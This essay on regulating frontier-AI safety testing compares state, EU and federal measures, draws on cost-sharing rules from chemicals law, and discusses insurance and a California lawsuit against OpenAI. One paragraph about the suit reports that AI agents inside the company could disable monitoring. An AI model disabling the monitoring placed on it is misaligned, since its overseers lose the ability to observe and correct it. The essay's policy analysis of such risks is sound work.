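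An earlier version of SB 813 went further towards common tests. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, it would have created a state commission to write minimum standards for assessing models and optional, more advanced ones. The final law has no such commission. Its working groups could still agree on a shared set of biology tests, but nobody would have to use them.

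Congress has not passed a comparable law. Two members, one from each party, have released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act (DLA Piper, 2026). It would have the federal government license verification organisations and require large developers to hire one for audits. Licensing would keep out the least competent auditors, but developers could still pick the most lenient licensed one. Virginia has ordered a study of a similar system.

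The White House accord of September 2026 asks for many of the same things without legal force. Each signatory promises internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives their reports. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets up no common auditor or single way of testing, although the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Those meetings might produce a shared test, or an easy minimum that no company exceeds.

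The accord has already had some effect. OpenAI cited it when announcing agreements with four outside assessors, ITPro reported. According to the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), it may make sense to turn the accord's steps into law later.

| Measure | Must the developer test? | Who learns the results? | Must developers share testing costs? | Who decides coverage? |
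|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | Yes, for four listed dangers | The AI Office, and the public in summary | No | The Code lists dangers, and each developer chooses its methods |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | According to its own framework | The public, in summary | No | Each developer |
| Illinois's SB 315 | The same, with a yearly audit of compliance | The auditor, and the public in redacted form | No, only the state's administrative costs | Each developer |
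| California's SB 813 | No | The client, while verifiers report yearly to the state | No | Nobody, though working groups may propose standards |
| White House accord | It promises to monitor capabilities | The company's board | No | Each developer |

### One registration per chemical

No AI law in the table makes developers split the cost of a test, but chemicals law has required companies to do so for decades. The EU's REACH regulation has applied since 2007 to companies that make or import at least one tonne of a substance a year. They must register information about the substance's hazards before selling it, and companies registering the same substance must do so jointly. One of them, the lead registrant, submits the shared safety data, and each company separately reports its production volumes and other business details.

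REACH bans repeating a test on vertebrate animals if a valid result exists. A newcomer must ask which studies exist and negotiate a price, and the owner must make every effort to agree on a cost that is "fair, transparent and non-discriminatory". Usually the newcomer buys a *letter of access*, which lets it rely on a study without owning it. If the talks fail, the newcomer can apply to the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA), which may let it rely on the study anyway. The owner can then claim a share of the cost in a national court.

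REACH also settles who runs a test when ECHA decides that one is missing. The registrants have 90 days to agree on who will do it. If they don't, ECHA names one of them, and they all share the cost equally. No AI law gives an agency the power to assign a test in this way.

American law reaches a similar result in a different way. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can order every maker of a chemical to test it. A company can apply for an exemption if somebody else is producing the same data, but it must then reimburse the tester. If the companies can't agree on the amount, the EPA's rules generally divide the cost according to each company's share of production. The duty to reimburse normally lasts for five years after the tester submits the data. If every company applies for an exemption and nobody volunteers to test, the EPA can reject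 all the applications, leaving every company in breach.

By REACH's final deadline for existing substances in 2018, companies had filed nearly 90,000 registrations covering about 21,500 substances, about four per substance. Very few registrations led to formal disputes, but small companies complained that letters of access were expensive and that they couldn't see what they were paying for. In 2016 the Commission responded with rules that require data owners to itemise their costs and agree on how to refund money when more companies join.

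American pesticide law has a similar duty to pay for a competitor's data, but the stakes are higher, so companies argue over the value of getting to market sooner as well as the cost of the tests. In a 1983 arbitration between the manufacturers Stauffer and PPG, the arbitrators awarded Stauffer half of its testing costs, plus a royalty on PPG's future sales that gave it part of the value of earlier market entry. AI developers would have the same argument, because a month's delay can cost them far more than a test.

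### A $10 million study and five developers

Suppose one $10 million laboratory study would be worth $6 million to each of five developers. It would be worth $30 million to them together, but none would pay for it alone.

| Rule | Studies | Total cost | Net gain per developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No duty | 0 | $0 | $0 |
| Each must have a study, with no sharing | 5 | $50 million | −$4 million |
| Each must have a study, and they split one equally | 1 | $10 million | $4 million |

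The law needs both a duty to test and a duty to share here. With only a duty to test, developers spend $40 million on repeat tests. If the law only requires reimbursement, a rival can read the published findings and deny that it relied on them. REACH avoids the second problem because a company can't sell its chemical without the data.

The duty also makes a deal easier to reach. When the five tried to agree voluntarily, the smaller ones preferred to let the largest pay for everything. Under the duty, a small developer that rejects a deal must pay the full $10 million itself, so even an equal share of $2 million looks attractive.

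Even with reimbursement, developers have a reason to wait. The developer that goes first pays $10 million now and collects $2 million from each of the four others later. Suppose the payments arrive after two years, the developer discounts future money at 10% a year, and a quarter of the payments never arrive because companies fail or dispute the bill. The $8 million it is owed is then worth 8 × 0.75/1.1², or about $5.0 million today. Going first therefore costs about $5.0 million after reimbursement, compared with $1.7 million in today's money for a developer that waits and pays its $2 million two years later.

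A developer gains about $1 million by going first if nobody else will act, but about $4.3 million by waiting while a rival goes first. So each developer would rather a rival went first, as in the volunteer's dilemma. A deadline means every developer needs the study by a certain date, but it doesn't determine which one starts.

A law could compensate the developer that goes first. If each of the others owed $3.0 million instead of $2 million, everyone would pay about $2.5 million in today's money, and waiting would no longer be cheaper. But the tester might then have little reason to control its spending, since the others would pay most of any extra cost. Collecting all five shares before the study starts would avoid both the incentive to wait and the risk of overspending, provided that somebody has the power to name the tester, as ECHA does.

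This example overstates the savings from cost-sharing because it treats AI models as if they were batches of the same chemical. Benzene is the same substance whichever company makes it, but a result for one model doesn't establish what another can do. Suppose $7 million of the study's cost covers the laboratory, the tasks and the comparison group, and $3 million covers testing one model. Five developers would then spend $7 million once and $3 million each, or $22 million in total, saving $28 million instead of $40 million.

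An AI rule would also need a different reimbursement period from TSCA's. Five years is reasonable for chemicals because a toxicity result can stay useful for decades, but models can outgrow a virology test within a year or two. The rule would have to collect the money early, because otherwise a developer could avoid paying by waiting until the test was useless.

The secrecy problem is easier to solve. With an AI equivalent of a letter of access, a developer could pay a third-party evaluator to test its model on secret questions and produce a score that regulators accept.

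### Liability and who would insure it

Liability would lead developer A in the earlier example to spend more on testing without anyone ordering it to, and would leave the choice of tests to the company that knows its model best. But an injured person would have to prove that the model contributed to the harm, which could be hard if an attacker used several models and a textbook.

Liability is a weaker deterrent when the harm exceeds what a company can pay. A developer with $20 billion in assets can lose no more from a $200 billion disaster than from a $20 billion one. Lawyers call such a company *judgment-proof*. Compulsory insurance is one remedy, because the insurer must hold enough money to pay and so has a reason to check what the developer is doing.

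Insurance gives policyholders less reason to be careful, an effect called moral hazard. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, explains that insurance reduces harm overall only if the insurer more than makes up for this, for example by monitoring the company or paying for safety research. Trout finds more room for insurers to reduce harm from catastrophic accidents that hurt outsiders than from ordinary product failures, because customers already punish companies for product failures.

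Whether an insurer would pay for a shared test depends partly on how many developers it covers. Suppose a $10 million test reduces each developer's yearly chance of a major accident by 0.1 percentage points, and each policy would pay out $5 billion for such an accident. The test would save the insurer an expected $5 million a year per developer. An insurer with one client would not buy the test for one year's savings, but an insurer with three would. If five insurers had one client each, they would wait for one another to buy the test, just as the developers did.

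The savings from testing also depend on the size of the policies. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though one source said the figure was much lower. At $300 million a policy, the test would save an insurer only $300,000 a year per developer, or $1.5 million if it covered all five. Ordinary insurers with limits like these will pay for tests for problems that cause frequent, modest claims, such as a chatbot giving a bank's customers wrong information, but probably not for tests of pandemic risk.

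Trout therefore recommends a narrow insurance mandate that covers catastrophic risks. It would encourage the creation of a specialised insurer for the few leading developers, ideally a mutual owned by its policyholders. He would bar pure captives, which are insurers owned by the one company they insure, because they keep the risk inside that company and provide no independent check. He works for a company that sells AI insurance, but says it did not fund the research. His proposal would also solve part of the assignment problem, since a single insurer covering five companies could see which dangers none of them had tested for.

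American nuclear law adds a stronger incentive for reactor owners to watch one another. If a reactor accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, the owners of every other commercial reactor have to contribute, up to roughly $160 million per reactor. A similar rule for AI would give Google a financial reason to care how OpenAI tests. But an insurer still needs to estimate the chance of a disaster, and AI has no record of major accidents to base an estimate on. A mutual insurer that underestimated the risk would collect too little money and have too little reason to pay for tests.

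California considered rewarding developers for outside checks with some protection from liability. The first version of SB 813 would have let the attorney general authorise private bodies to certify models. If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. Lawmakers dropped this provision. It would have given developers a good reason to pay for certification, but also a reason to choose an undemanding certifier and do little more. If liability raised the amount that developer A would spend on testing from $10 million to $40 million, a certificate that halved the liability would lower that amount to $25 million.

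### California's suit against OpenAI

A pending case may show how liability applies to testing itself. On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face. He calls OpenAI's conduct a public nuisance and wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up profits from risky practices, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that his office called the attack "entirely foreseeable", saying OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous.

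OpenAI answers that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major laboratory has found, and points to the reports it published and the safeguards it strengthened. No court has yet tested either side's claims, including Bonta's allegation that the attack was one of 80 known incidents, reported in AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026).

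The suit concerns harm during a dangerous capability evaluation. If California wins, developers will have a stronger reason to isolate their test environments and pay someone to check them, which would benefit everyone. But they could lower their legal risk by running fewer hacking tests. A court order would avoid this if it punished poor containment and made clear that developers are still expected to test. Bonta might also get these terms in a settlement, though they would bind only OpenAI.

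The case could make developers more secretive or less. In his complaint, Bonta uses OpenAI's own publications against it, including its report that AI agents inside the company could disable monitoring. Lawyers at other companies may now advise against publishing such findings. But Bonta also blames OpenAI's lack of transparency for leaving the full extent of the problem unknown, so withholding findings carries a legal risk too. A law could make publishing less risky by barring courts from treating a promptly disclosed test result as evidence of fault, while still letting them punish a company that ignored the result.

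The suit also relies on California's law against unfair and fraudulent business practices, and alleges that OpenAI's safety promises were deceptive. If the court accepts that argument, states could try it against a company that signed the White House accord and never hired an auditor. Voluntary promises would then have some legal force, and companies would probably word them more vaguely.

### Objections to legal duties

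Moving an office from San Francisco to Texas would do little to help a developer avoid strict state laws, because those laws also apply to models it offers to customers in the states that passed them. Even so, a common worry is that strict laws will drive developers away, and California has a lot to lose. The Los Angeles Times cites a report that the state attracted about 90% of American venture capital in 2026, with about half of the money going to OpenAI and Anthropic. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that, because of the laws' reach, California, New York and Illinois have in effect set a national standard. According to MultiState, OpenAI has endorsed the three laws as the basis for one. The Illinois bill met little resistance in the legislature, passing 110 to 0 in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

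The bigger gap is the developers these laws barely cover. A foreign company can publish a model's weights without an office or a paying customer in Illinois, and a developer with less than $500 million in revenue is exempt from the audit. Even if a state enforced its law perfectly against six companies, the most dangerous model could come from another developer.

Laws can also go out of date. If Illinois had written TroubleshootingBench into its statute, developers would soon have had to run a test that no longer distinguished between models. These laws avoid that problem by not naming a test, but they do set thresholds in computing power, and a more efficient developer might build a dangerous model below them. The Commission can change the European threshold without a new law, while Illinois would have to amend its statute. A good compromise is for the law to list the dangers and let an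 agency update the tests every year.

Officials know less than the companies they regulate, and the American chemicals law shows how that can prevent testing. Before a 2016 reform, the EPA generally had to show that a chemical might be risky, or that many people were exposed to it, before it could order tests, but it often needed the tests to show this. By 2009, according to the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, the EPA had required testing for fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals in use when its reviews began in 1979. REACH, the EU's chemicals law, made companies responsible for providing safety data and collected data on thousands of substances. An AI law could likewise require developers to show that they had tested for listed dangers, so that officials would not first have to prove a model was dangerous.

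Better-informed companies can also weaken a rule before it takes effect. A draft of the June 2026 executive order on hacking tests proposed a 90-day window for government review before release, but the signed version allows up to 30 days. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) quotes a consultant who attributes the delay in signing to industry pushback. A shorter window may have been reasonable, but officials would struggle to argue against one without their own estimate of how long a thorough test takes.

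Superficial compliance seems the hardest problem to fix. Even under REACH, which places a strong duty on companies to provide data, much of the data has been poor. Of the 286 registrations that ECHA checked in 2018, about three-quarters lacked important safety information. ECHA concentrates on registrations it suspects are deficient, so the overall share is probably lower, but companies had clearly learned that an incomplete file could get a chemical onto the market. Trout cites critics who found that insurers, too, sometimes encourage clients to comply superficially or hide information.

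AI auditors have even less to check against. At a hearing on AB 1405, reported by Citizen Portal, Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce called a registry premature because the field lacks objective standards for judging auditors. A supporter of the bill answered that businesses couldn't work without audited accounts. The lack of standards is a better reason to write them quickly than to delay the registry, since auditors and evaluators will learn what works mainly by doing audits. But until standards exist, an auditor in Illinois could truthfully certify that a developer had followed its framework even if the framework's only biology test was one that every model now passes.
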